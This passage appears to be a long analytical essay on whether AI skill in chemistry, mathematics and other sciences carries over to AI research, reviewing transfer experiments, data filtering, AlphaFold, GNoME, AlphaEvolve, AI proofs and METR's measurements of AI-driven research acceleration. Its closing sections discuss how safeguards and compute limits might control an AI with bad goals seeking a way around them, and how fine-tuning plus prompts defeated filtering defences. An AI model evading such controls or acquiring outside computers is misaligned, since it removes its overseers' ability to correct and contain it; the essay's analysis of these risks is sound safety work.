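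Transfer was also weaker on harder problems. Practice in other fields helped with easy programming exercises, considerably less with competition-level ones, and hardly at all with the hardest tests, such as the abstract visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. In a separate experiment by Cheng and colleagues, training on mostly hard mathematics problems instead of a mixture raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, from 15.8 to 21.7 per cent, but lowered the score on HumanEval, the easy programming test, from 82.3 to 73.1 per cent. It made little difference on harder programming problems. Invention is harder than anything on these tests, so if the trend continued, practice at inventing molecules would contribute little to inventing learning algorithms. However, this extrapolation goes far beyond the evidence, which comes from a small model trained for a few hundred steps.

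Cheng and colleagues also trained one model on all six fields at once. It did about as well in each field as a model trained only on that field, and sometimes better. This result doesn't support Goldfeder and colleagues' warning that tasks compete for space inside a network, although six fields are few, and the combined model had six times as many problems to learn from. The result gives companies a reason to train one model on everything, and that model would be able to do AI research as well as chemistry.

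### Later training experiments

The transfer is also uneven. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports what happened when researchers trained specialists in four fields by reinforcement learning and tested each of them in the other three. Nine of the twelve combinations improved on the original model. Mathematics was the best field to learn from, with gains in all three others and one of 25.9 points in general reasoning. Training in SQL, a language for querying databases, lowered the result in mathematics by 4 points. SQL was also the hardest field to help from outside. (These figures are guaranteed minimum accuracies that the researchers calculated, rather than ordinary test scores.)

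A developer would therefore need to know where chemistry falls between mathematics and SQL. Chemistry involves a lot of mathematics but also many facts about individual compounds, and none of these experiments trained a model on chemistry alone.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the gains in mathematics come from learning mathematics. It compares training on problems with checkable answers to training on ordinary chat requests, where a second model judges the quality of each reply. The chat training improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did. But models improved at open-ended requests only if another model had judged their replies during training, and they improved more when the training requests were more open-ended. The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and answered in a single turn without extended reasoning.

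This asymmetry could matter for AI research because only part of that work is checkable. A program can check whether a new training method lowers a model's error, but it can't easily check whether a question is worth a year's work. Training on checkable chemistry might therefore improve a model at the first kind of task and not the second, though these experiments didn't test that.

Epoch's August 2026 list of open questions includes how well reinforcement learning generalises, and mentions two signs that it improves models somewhat beyond the tasks they have practised. Models have become better at puzzles from a game that Epoch keeps secret, so developers are unlikely to have trained them on it. They also rebuild large software packages almost as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Epoch was less sure about tasks less like those they practised, especially tasks that are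 hard to check.

### Leaving a subject out

The opposite experiment is to remove a subject from the training data and see what other abilities are lost. It is also a small-scale version of Drexler's proposal. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to produce language models with little knowledge of biological weapons. They listed words typical of papers on dangerous biology and removed every document that contained at least two of them. In another version of the filter, a small AI classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The strictest filter removed 8.4 per cent of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent from the final stage. The team then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter.

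The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder format of a test about dangerous biology, which required them to judge each answer separately instead of comparing the options. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss in unrelated abilities, measured with questions on 53 other academic subjects and tests of common sense and reading. The filtered models also resisted relearning the dangerous biology during up to 10,000 further training steps on about 300 million tokens of text about it.

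So a general model can lack one part of science and keep the rest, as Drexler would predict. But most of the questions were about facts, such as which mutations appeared in a particular strain of influenza, and Drexler's own argument explains why a model can't work those out. It would be more surprising if a model competent in the rest of mathematics and computing couldn't work out anything about training neural networks, and this experiment didn't test that.

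In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine from a model's training data while preserving the closely related subject of biology. They hid individual words and phrases about medicine, so the model could still learn from the rest of the page. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. It predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Deleting whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to training with about a thirtieth of the computing power.

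The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as model size increased from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At least in this range, that counts against the worry that a better learner will learn more from whatever a filter misses. The filtered models still improved at medicine as they grew, but much more slowly than the unfiltered ones. However, 1.8 billion parameters is very small for a language model in 2026, so the result doesn't show what a system able to found a new science would do with a few papers the filter missed.

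Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2 as an older example of why stray text matters. OpenAI trained it on English web pages, where the only French was an occasional phrase quoted inside an English page. Researchers could still get it to produce some basic French.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

Filtering a subject out of a model's training data does little good if a user can supply it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions about dangerous biology, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Filtering had not damaged their ability to read and use the biology they were given.

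However, the questions were designed to be easy for a reader who had the abstract, so that someone with no training in biology could answer them. The result shows that the filtered models could find a fact in a paragraph. An AI chemist with a machine-learning textbook in its prompt would also have to combine the facts, spot which of them mattered for a new problem and design experiments.

O'Brien and colleagues also blocked this by adding a second kind of training, which scrambles a model's internal processing whenever the forbidden topic comes up. Models with both protections resisted answering even when given the abstract. But when the researchers combined further training on the topic with an abstract in the prompt, every defence failed. For Drexler, that is a reason to control what a specialist is given while it works, as well as its training data.

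The language models in *Introducing talkie*, trained on text from before 1931, faced a harder version of the test because they had to write programs rather than find facts. They had very limited success, even with 100 attempts at each problem. Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as adding two numbers, or a small change to an example in the prompt. In the best case, a model saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests that it had some idea of what reversing an operation means.

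Even this filter let through a few later texts, because they had the wrong dates or appeared as modern introductions to older works. As a result, the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, learned that Franklin Roosevelt had been president and learned some details of the Second World War.

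## Discoveries by specialised systems and by general models

The models in the filtering experiments were too small to discover anything. Specialised systems that have made discoveries are the most direct counterexample to the argument, because they advance a science but can't do AI research. In mathematics, though, general models have replaced specialised systems since 2024.

### What AlphaFold does

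DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, a string of letters that stand for the 20 kinds of amino acid. It searches databases for similar proteins from other species and aligns their sequences. Positions that change together across species are probably touching in the folded protein. For example, a positively charged amino acid may sit against a negative one. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein holds together better when another mutation reverses the other. A neural network passes this evidence back and forth between the aligned sequences and a grid with one cell for every pair of positions. It then turns the grid into coordinates for the atoms and gives each position a confidence score from 0 to 100.

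DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. In an international contest in 2020, the network's typical error along a protein's backbone was about a tenth of a nanometre, less than the width of a carbon atom. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

People still have to decide which protein matters in a disease, find out how it moves and what it does, and make and test a drug. AlphaFold 2 can't help anyone design a neural network, because it can't accept questions about one or write code. It has neither competence in machine learning nor the ability to learn the subject from a textbook.

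But the argument about pivotal acts concerns invention, and in their later conversation Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that AlphaFold does very little of that. Ngo suggested that it would do only a very small proportion of the work of inventing nanotechnology, because it can't generate new abstract concepts. Yudkowsky said this was why DeepMind had not taken over the world the year before. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules, but it has the same limitation.

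### New materials

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, another DeepMind system, which looks for stable crystals. A crystal is stable if no mixture of other substances made from the same atoms has lower energy. Suppose a compound has an energy of −2.50 electronvolts per atom and the best competing mixture has −2.47. The difference is 0.03, so a program that judges stability must predict energies more accurately than that. GNoME's typical error was 0.011 electronvolts per atom.

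The search ran in rounds. In each round, a program generated candidate crystals, mostly by swapping elements in known ones, and GNoME's network predicted their energies. The researchers checked the promising candidates with a slower calculation based on quantum mechanics and added the results to the network's training data. The share of GNoME's picks that passed this check rose from under 6 per cent to over 80 per cent. The search produced 2.2 million candidates, of which about 380,000 remained stable when compared with one another. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them.

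Chemists questioned how much of this was discovery. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many entries put two metals in a regular pattern where a real crystal would probably mix them at random, and others contained rare radioactive elements such as promethium. A robotic laboratory in Berkeley used GNoME's data in choosing its targets, and its team reported that it made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) examined the laboratory's measurements and concluded that it had made nothing new, often because the product was a known compound with its metals mixed at random.

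Microsoft's MatterGen works in the other direction, starting from a property the user specifies, such as stiffness. It gradually rearranges random atoms into a crystal that should have that property. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni and colleagues (2025) asked for a bulk modulus (resistance to squeezing) of 200 gigapascals. Their collaborators made one of the suggested compounds, which contained tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and measured 169 gigapascals. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt replied that chemists had reported the same compound in 1972, with its metals mixed at random, and that it was in MatterGen's training data.

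These criticisms weaken the counterexample. GNoME and MatterGen are very good at proposing compounds within a framework that chemists had already established, though some of those compounds were already known. They don't show a narrow system doing anything like founding a field. People chose the properties, ran the furnaces and had to recognise which compounds weren't new.

The field may also be moving away from narrow systems. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who helped lead GNoME, left in 2025 to co-found Periodic Labs, a company that aims to have AI systems plan experiments for automated laboratories. Language models that can do this can usually write machine-learning code too, but the speed of laboratory experiments still limits how fast they can learn.

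### Combining narrow tools

Ngo found Yudkowsky's point about concepts fairly persuasive, but he expected people to find increasingly clever ways to use narrow systems, so that the systems did more and more of the work. Besides objecting that practice data was scarce, Yudkowsky gave an economic reason for doubt. He expected companies to build products that were mostly human work plus one thing an AI did well, make billions, and stop there. He thought narrow AI would face huge barriers to doing huge things quickly.

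Protein design has since produced a good example of Ngo's point. In *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (2023), Watson and colleagues designed proteins that stick to a chosen target, such as part of a flu virus. One network, RFdiffusion, shaped a protein backbone to fit the target. Another, ProteinMPNN, chose amino acids that should fold into that backbone. AlphaFold 2 then predicted the shape from the amino acids alone, and the team discarded designs where the prediction didn't match the intended shape. In the laboratory, about a fifth of the designs they tested stuck to their targets, a far higher rate than earlier methods had achieved. Together, the three networks produced new, working proteins, though none of them could do AI research.

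People did the AI research instead. They recognised that choosing the amino acids was a separate problem, then designed and trained a network for it. A project to build nanomachines this way would run into many more such problems, each requiring an existing tool or a team able to invent one. Ngo's route can therefore avoid using an AI that does AI research, but it can proceed only as fast as human AI researchers can supply the tools.

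### One system for mathematics and for training

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, is evidence for the opposite conclusion. A person gives it a starting program and a second program that scores the results. Google's general-purpose Gemini language models read the best programs so far and propose changes. The system then runs and scores each new version, and the best ones go into the next round.

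*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system of that name tackled more than 50 open problems in mathematics, matching the best known answer on about 75 per cent of them and improving on it in about 20 per cent. One improvement was in multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48, including for complex numbers. DeepMind's earlier AlphaTensor, a specialised system built to search for such methods, had needed only 47, but only in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

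Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve its own computing. It found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the computing power in Google's data centres, and it sped up an important piece of the code that trains Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. Code that runs 23 per cent faster takes 1 − 1/1.23, or about 19 per cent, less time. If that saved 1 per cent of the total, the piece had been taking up roughly a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5 per cent.

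This is AI research in a modest sense, since it improved the code behind a training run and not the way the model learns. But it closely matches Yudkowsky's example of the cars. Even if AlphaEvolve had been built only for mathematics, it could have sped up AI training once someone wrote a different scoring program. It isn't a clear case of transfer, because Gemini had learned both mathematics and programming before AlphaEvolve existed. The method also needs a quick automatic score, which chemists seldom have for a molecule they must make before they can test it.

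### From specialised provers to general models

In 2024 the best-known mathematical AIs were specialised. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* describes one from Meta that looked for Lyapunov functions, quantities a little like energy that mathematicians use to show that a moving system will stay stable. It found them for 10.1 per cent of randomly generated problems, against 2.1 per cent for earlier algorithms. It needed a lot of human guidance.

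The same year, two DeepMind systems together scored 28 out of 42 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. ZME Science's *DeepMind AI Matches Top Students in Solving Math Olympiad Problems* explains that one of them, AlphaProof, learned by trial and error to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Too few problems were written in Lean, so DeepMind trained another network to translate a million problems into it. This closely resembles Ngo's suggestion that one narrow system could supply the practice another lacked. The method worked even though many of the translations were faulty. AlphaProof could still practise on a mistranslated problem and have its proof checked, but there is no equally easy way to check nanomachines.

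In July 2025, experimental general models from OpenAI and DeepMind each scored 35 on that year's olympiad, enough for gold, writing in ordinary English within the contestants' time limit. Developers also continued to train models specifically for mathematics. DeepSeekMath-V2, a Chinese model from November 2025, scored 118 out of 120 on the problems of the Putnam, a very hard contest for North American undergraduates. But its developers had started from a general language model and specialised it only in the last stage of training.

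The results of 2026 came from general models, as far as their developers have described them. The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points, with neighbours one unit apart, gives 1,998,000 pairs. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* recounts how Paul Erdős did slightly better in 1946 with a much finer grid, spaced so that points several steps apart formed pairs. The number of pairs in his grids grows a little faster than *n*, but more slowly than *n* raised to any fixed power above 1, and he conjectured that no arrangement could exceed that limit. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements that exceed it. OpenAI describes the model as a new general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed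 at this problem in particular.

In July, Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, a general model, to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. The conjecture said that if a function built from polynomials stretches volume by the same amount everywhere, another set of polynomials can always undo it.

In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, with a proof that originally came from an internal Anthropic model. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The standard method takes about *n*² steps, and computer scientists had assumed for decades that nobody could lower the exponent. They had assumed much the same about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* points in a network, where the standard method takes about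 *n*³ steps. The exponents are now 1.9992 and 2.9995. It is unclear from the record how much special training in mathematics the model had, so this result is weaker evidence about general models than the unit distance proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the function's zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the minimum share of these zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. The model was an unreleased research version of Claude running in Claude Code, a tool for programmers.

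The way it worked is more informative than the number. A member of staff who was not a mathematician, and who contributed mostly encouragement, asked it to try the hypothesis itself. It tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. When he asked again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of Python scripts, ran thousands of numerical checks on known zeros and reviewed one another's work. The successful argument combined methods from several existing papers.

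The full proof followed on 20 November. Alpöge began with Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Stepanov's proof relies on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced the technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge says that towards the end Claude far outpaced him. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he used an internal version of the model. The proof was therefore the joint work of a general model and the expert who steered it.

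Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent programs had checked it, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and other Anthropic staff used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines within a week, so its original length was a misleading sign of brute force.

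Mathematicians also want to know whether the AI formed any new concepts, which is the ability Yudkowsky said AlphaFold lacked. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating on a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which an OpenAI model had proved in October. Keating said the October proof used many things people had already toyed with but hadn't put together. His first impression was that the November proof was quite different. If his impression holds up, the November proof would be better evidence of concept-forming than anything AlphaFold or GNoME has done, though some of the credit would be Alpöge's.

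### The predictions of 2021

Yudkowsky had thought it possible to build a shallow theorem-prover that would make up for its lack of understanding with a very wide memory and a very deep search. Ngo said he was instead imagining a mind that understood mathematics more deeply than people do but perhaps understood nothing else. Developers built broader models that can also write software and discuss history, so we can't tell from the results whether either kind of narrow system would have worked.

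In the later conversation, Ngo made what he called an advance prediction that mathematics is like Go and can therefore be done shallowly. Yudkowsky also had a sense that mathematics was shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go. AI has now proved the most famous conjecture in mathematics, and nobody has invented self-replicating nanomachines. This order of events fits both views, so it doesn't favour either of them.

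It is harder to say whether the proofs were shallow. The August result looks much like wide memory and deep search, given the 650 failed ideas and the combination of known papers. But according to Anthropic, the decisive step came when Claude treated as a single space what others had kept separate. That sounds like a small example of finding a new way to represent a question, which is one of Yudkowsky's steps of invention.

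Yudkowsky had also asked whether GPT-5, if it were GPT-3 with more layers and more training, would write correct science papers, and his answer was still largely no. He then imagined people in 2026, five years later, getting such papers from shallow methods in some other way. In that case, he thought, the system might have learned shallow things that add up to something deep. He left open the possibility that training a model to do science could succeed, but thought success would probably mean the developers had gone "beyond the point of safe shallowness".

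This makes his view difficult to test, since under it a model that fails at science is shallow and one that succeeds has probably become deep. Researchers need a sign of depth other than the success itself, and the obvious one is whether the model's ability extends to fields it hasn't practised.

### From proofs to AI research

The mathematical results can't provide that sign, because the models were also trained on programming tasks and on text about machine learning. The results fit Yudkowsky's default claim, since the same system has both abilities. The experiments with models trained only on mathematics are better evidence of transfer, although those models were far weaker.

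The transfer may even have run from computing to mathematics, which is the reverse of what the argument about nanotechnology depends on. In August, Anthropic ran Claude in a programming tool, where it worked on the zeta function by writing scripts, running tests, dividing a large job among many workers and checking their results. These are everyday tasks in AI research, so Claude's skill at software could have helped it with the mathematics.

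Understanding AI says that solving the Riemann hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical optimisation that goes into making AI models more capable, but that nobody knows for sure whether faster progress will follow. The similarity is only partial. Mathematicians can confirm a proof by checking every step, while AI researchers usually have to train a network to learn whether an idea works. Trying 650 bad ideas takes little compute in mathematics and fairly little on small networks, but it would take a prohibitive amount on the largest ones.

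The 3SUM result shows that a great theorem need not lead to better AI. Reducing the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 divides the number of steps by *n*^0.0008. Leaving constant factors aside, the new method becomes twice as fast as the old one only when the list has about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. AlphaEvolve's rewritten code, which will never be as famous, shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent.

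## Whether AI research ability comes first, and what that means for weak pivotal acts

Google could judge AlphaEvolve's new training code by running and timing it, but nobody can test a design for self-replicating nanomachines that way because nobody can build them yet. AI may therefore become good at AI research well before it can invent nanotechnology. That order would matter to anyone hoping for a weak pivotal act, which means using an AI too weak to be dangerous to stop other developers. It would make an AI that is superb at nanotechnology but bad at AI research harder to build, even if learning chemistry did nothing to improve an AI's grasp of machine learning.

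### What each kind of research needs

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, is a small-scale example of AI research. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 steps. The training runs on eight GPUs, so an attempt costs about 80 cents at $3 an hour per GPU. The robotic laboratory in Berkeley that used GNoME's data tried to make 58 compounds in 17 days. One eight-GPU machine could finish about 12,000 training runs in that time, one after another.

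Researchers can also settle most arguments by timing runs. One run may be fast by luck, but they can repeat it ten times for $8. Chemists could not check the Berkeley team's disputed compounds as quickly.

METR interviewed two of the speedrun's most active contributors and estimated that a gain of 1 per cent takes about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. The 33-fold speed-up equals about 350 such gains, so at that price it would have cost less than $900,000 and taken one person almost three years. METR calls its estimate very uncertain, and the early gains were probably cheaper. Most of the contributors' hours went into ideas that failed, so this kind of work suits an AI that can keep producing ideas, as long as failed attempts remain inexpensive.

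Materials science and nanotechnology offer an AI much less of this:

| | AI research | Materials science | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Little that predicts results in advance | Known physics, hard to calculate for real materials | Known physics, but no tested way to design whole machines |
| Code | Most of the work | Simulation and data analysis | Simulation and design |
| A small experiment | Minutes, for about a dollar | Hours to weeks in a laboratory | Often months, if it is possible at all |
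| Automatic scoring | Easy for speed and error, hard for the value of an idea | Easy in simulation, often disputed in the laboratory | Easy for simulated parts, but there is no whole machine to score |
| Training data | Vast amounts of public code and papers | Many known crystals, few published failures | Hardly any working examples |
| Physical labour | Little, once the computers are running | Making, heating and measuring samples | Building and inspecting parts a few atoms wide |

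AI research has the weakest theory of the three. Chemists know the equations that govern electrons, even if they can't solve them exactly for a large molecule. AI researchers have nothing comparable, and usually have to train a network to learn whether a change helps. Experiments on small networks are fast, so an AI can make up for much of the missing theory by running many of them. But results on small networks don't always hold for large ones, and a full-sized training run can take months and a great many chips. The final tests in AI research may therefore be slower and more expensive than most chemistry experiments.

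AI companies also have a strong reason to automate AI research before anything else. They do it themselves, they can tell when somebody has done it well, and they profit from improvements.

Cheap experiments haven't yet been enough to make AI a great researcher. METR gave six models a version of the speedrun that people had already optimised heavily, with up to $10,000 to spend on each attempt. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when checked, GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent, and Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5 per cent. METR also estimated the budget at which a model and a person would give equal value for money, which was between $0 and $3,300 depending on the model. Above that budget, the person was better value. Stronger models have appeared since, so the figure has probably risen.

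AI can master one part of another science before it can do much AI research, as AlphaFold 2 did in 2020. But a pivotal act would need the whole job of invention, from choosing the problem to getting a working result, and that whole job looks easier in AI research than in other sciences.

### What the order would change

If general models become good AI researchers before any AI can invent nanotechnology, the first AI able to invent it would, by default, be a later version of one of those models. It would already be able to do AI research, having learned it from code, papers and practice in the field, without needing any transfer from chemistry.

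A developer who wanted an AI that was good at chemistry but poor at AI research would have to build it that way on purpose. Drexler's method is one way to do this, but it would take time, and the resulting system might well be worse at chemistry. Yudkowsky's claim about what happens by default would therefore hold however much ability transfers between fields. Transfer would still matter to anyone building the specialized system, because strong transfer could bring back the AI research ability they had deliberately left out.

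The order also affects who could build the specialist. Drexler's 2015 proposal uses an AI that can already improve AI to produce narrow systems. A nanotechnology system made this way might be weak enough to be safe, but the plan would still depend on controlling the AI that built it, which would be too powerful to be safe. A weak pivotal act was supposed to avoid that dependence. People could build the specialist themselves, as they built the three networks that now design proteins, but they would be working at human speed while other companies had automated researchers.

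### AI doing AI research in late 2026

Tests can partly establish how far ahead AI research ability is. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported METR's latest results. Models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and on coding and optimisation the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

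The models did much worse on tasks where success depended on judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, a normal piece of AI research, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is an unusual test of AI research ability but requires assessing reasoning without an answer key.

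Companies have begun to publish how well AI performs on their research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 per cent for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggled with planning experiments and research judgment, and that their apparently finished work could contain mistakes that took people a long time to correct.

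OpenAI's agents therefore succeed about half the time on tasks of around three hours, whereas METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours. Some of this gap comes from how METR measures length. Ramez Naam, a writer who thinks the popular charts exaggerate, points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR times skilled programmers, and that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. That could explain a ninefold gap, but not the larger gaps when the standard is 80 per cent success. By Naam's calculation, agents reach that standard only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, some 33 and 41 times shorter than estimates based on benchmarks. METR's tasks have mostly been self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and real research often has neither quality. An agent that fails one short task in five can be very useful to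 a researcher who checks its work, but it would struggle to work alone.

Google DeepMind was the most cautious of the large companies. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. DeepMind's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company saw no significant speed-up in its own progress. It attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment.

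By the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports his view that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Gemini's abilities. DeepMind had released more models since October, so something may have changed, but an interview is weaker evidence than a measurement. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports that Pichai, Google's chief executive, had described agents and researchers working together on new models and said the company was "pretty far from the end state". All three accounts fit reasonably well with an AI that speeds up its builders without replacing them.

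The largest reported effect is at Anthropic. METR examined the company's internal data and staff from August to October and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that researchers were mostly using the models as assistants, and that in informal polls some staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

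METR rightly treated the polls as very weak evidence, but a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a much smaller one for the company. If AI makes 45 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and doesn't change the rest, the whole job takes 0.55 + 0.45/12, or about 59 per cent, of the time it used to, which makes it about 1.7 times as fast.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's index also consists of tasks that are easy to check. Epoch AI had earlier found faster progress too, mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to tasks that are harder to check. The cause is also disputed. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not responsible, while Naam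 cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

According to Inc. Russia (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in a letter on 30 November that Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic had not yet seen a new model developed without people.

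### A forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its mind because of METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the study implied progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even the version of their model that predicted the fastest progress had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4 per cent.

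They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human team in the world without any AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat the top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their two methods give different dates. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, the median date for the AI researcher was February 2027. Extending the trend in how much faster employees said they were working gave mid-2028. TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. The lower estimate seems sensible, since the forecast depends so heavily on one study with most of its evidence missing.

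If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI research ability would come first, but perhaps only by months. A developer who waited for a superhuman AI researcher before starting on a safe nanotechnologist would have very little time to finish it. But Lifland and colleagues' second milestone covers work that people can do at a desk, and inventing nanotechnology may also take a long series of experiments, which could lengthen the gap.

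### Laboratory science in 2026

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026) draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers. It describes how agents have already changed programming and may soon bring the same change to science by proposing hypotheses and designing experiments. The biggest concern it describes is how anyone will check all the ideas.

The Berkeley laboratory worked through about 3.4 target compounds a day. At that rate, it would need nearly ten months for a thousand proposals, which a general model might write in an afternoon. One machine could test a thousand proposals for the NanoGPT speedrun in less than a day and a half. Companies can build more robots, and simulation can eliminate many candidates first, as it did for GNoME, but people still have to find out whether the remaining candidates work and whether anybody has made them before.

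So AI has got further with AI research than with laboratory science, for the expected reasons. The evidence for this lead is weaker in the hardest parts of AI research. If inventing a new kind of learning algorithm and inventing nanotechnology both take the judgment that models lacked in METR's tests, the two abilities might arrive at about the same time, even if AI has automated much of the easier work by then.

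### Having an ability and using it

Even if every AI that can invent nanotechnology can also improve AI, such an AI might still be safe because it doesn't use the second ability, or because something stops it from doing so.

Companies already sell AI on this basis. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic says that both products use the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Both products therefore have the same ability to do dangerous biology, and the safeguards determine who can use that ability.

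Yudkowsky also hopes to limit how an AI uses its abilities, so that it spends almost no thought on dangerous topics it doesn't need. He calls such a system possible but not "passively" safe. In point 9 of his list, published by MIRI, he compares it to a nuclear core that will melt down unless people actively maintain the features that keep it stable. So he and someone who trusts safeguards could agree on how far competence in science and engineering carries over to AI research and still disagree about whether to turn the system on.

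Fable's safeguards are only a modest precedent, because they mainly protect against misuse by customers. A safeguard on an AI nanotechnologist would also have to work if the AI itself had bad goals and was looking for a way around it. AI research would be particularly hard to block. A question about making a virus more dangerous stands out among ordinary requests, but a nanotechnologist may have good reason to train neural networks regularly, to simulate molecules better. The safeguard would have to distinguish a network that predicts how atoms move from one that could become a better AI.

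Limiting an AI's access to computers may be easier than controlling what it thinks about. An AI with a good idea for a new architecture still needs chips to train a model, and a developer can decide how many it gets. This protection fails if the AI gains access to other computers or persuades somebody to try the idea. It is a form of control and doesn't rely on the AI being incapable of AI research.

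### Dangers that need no AI research

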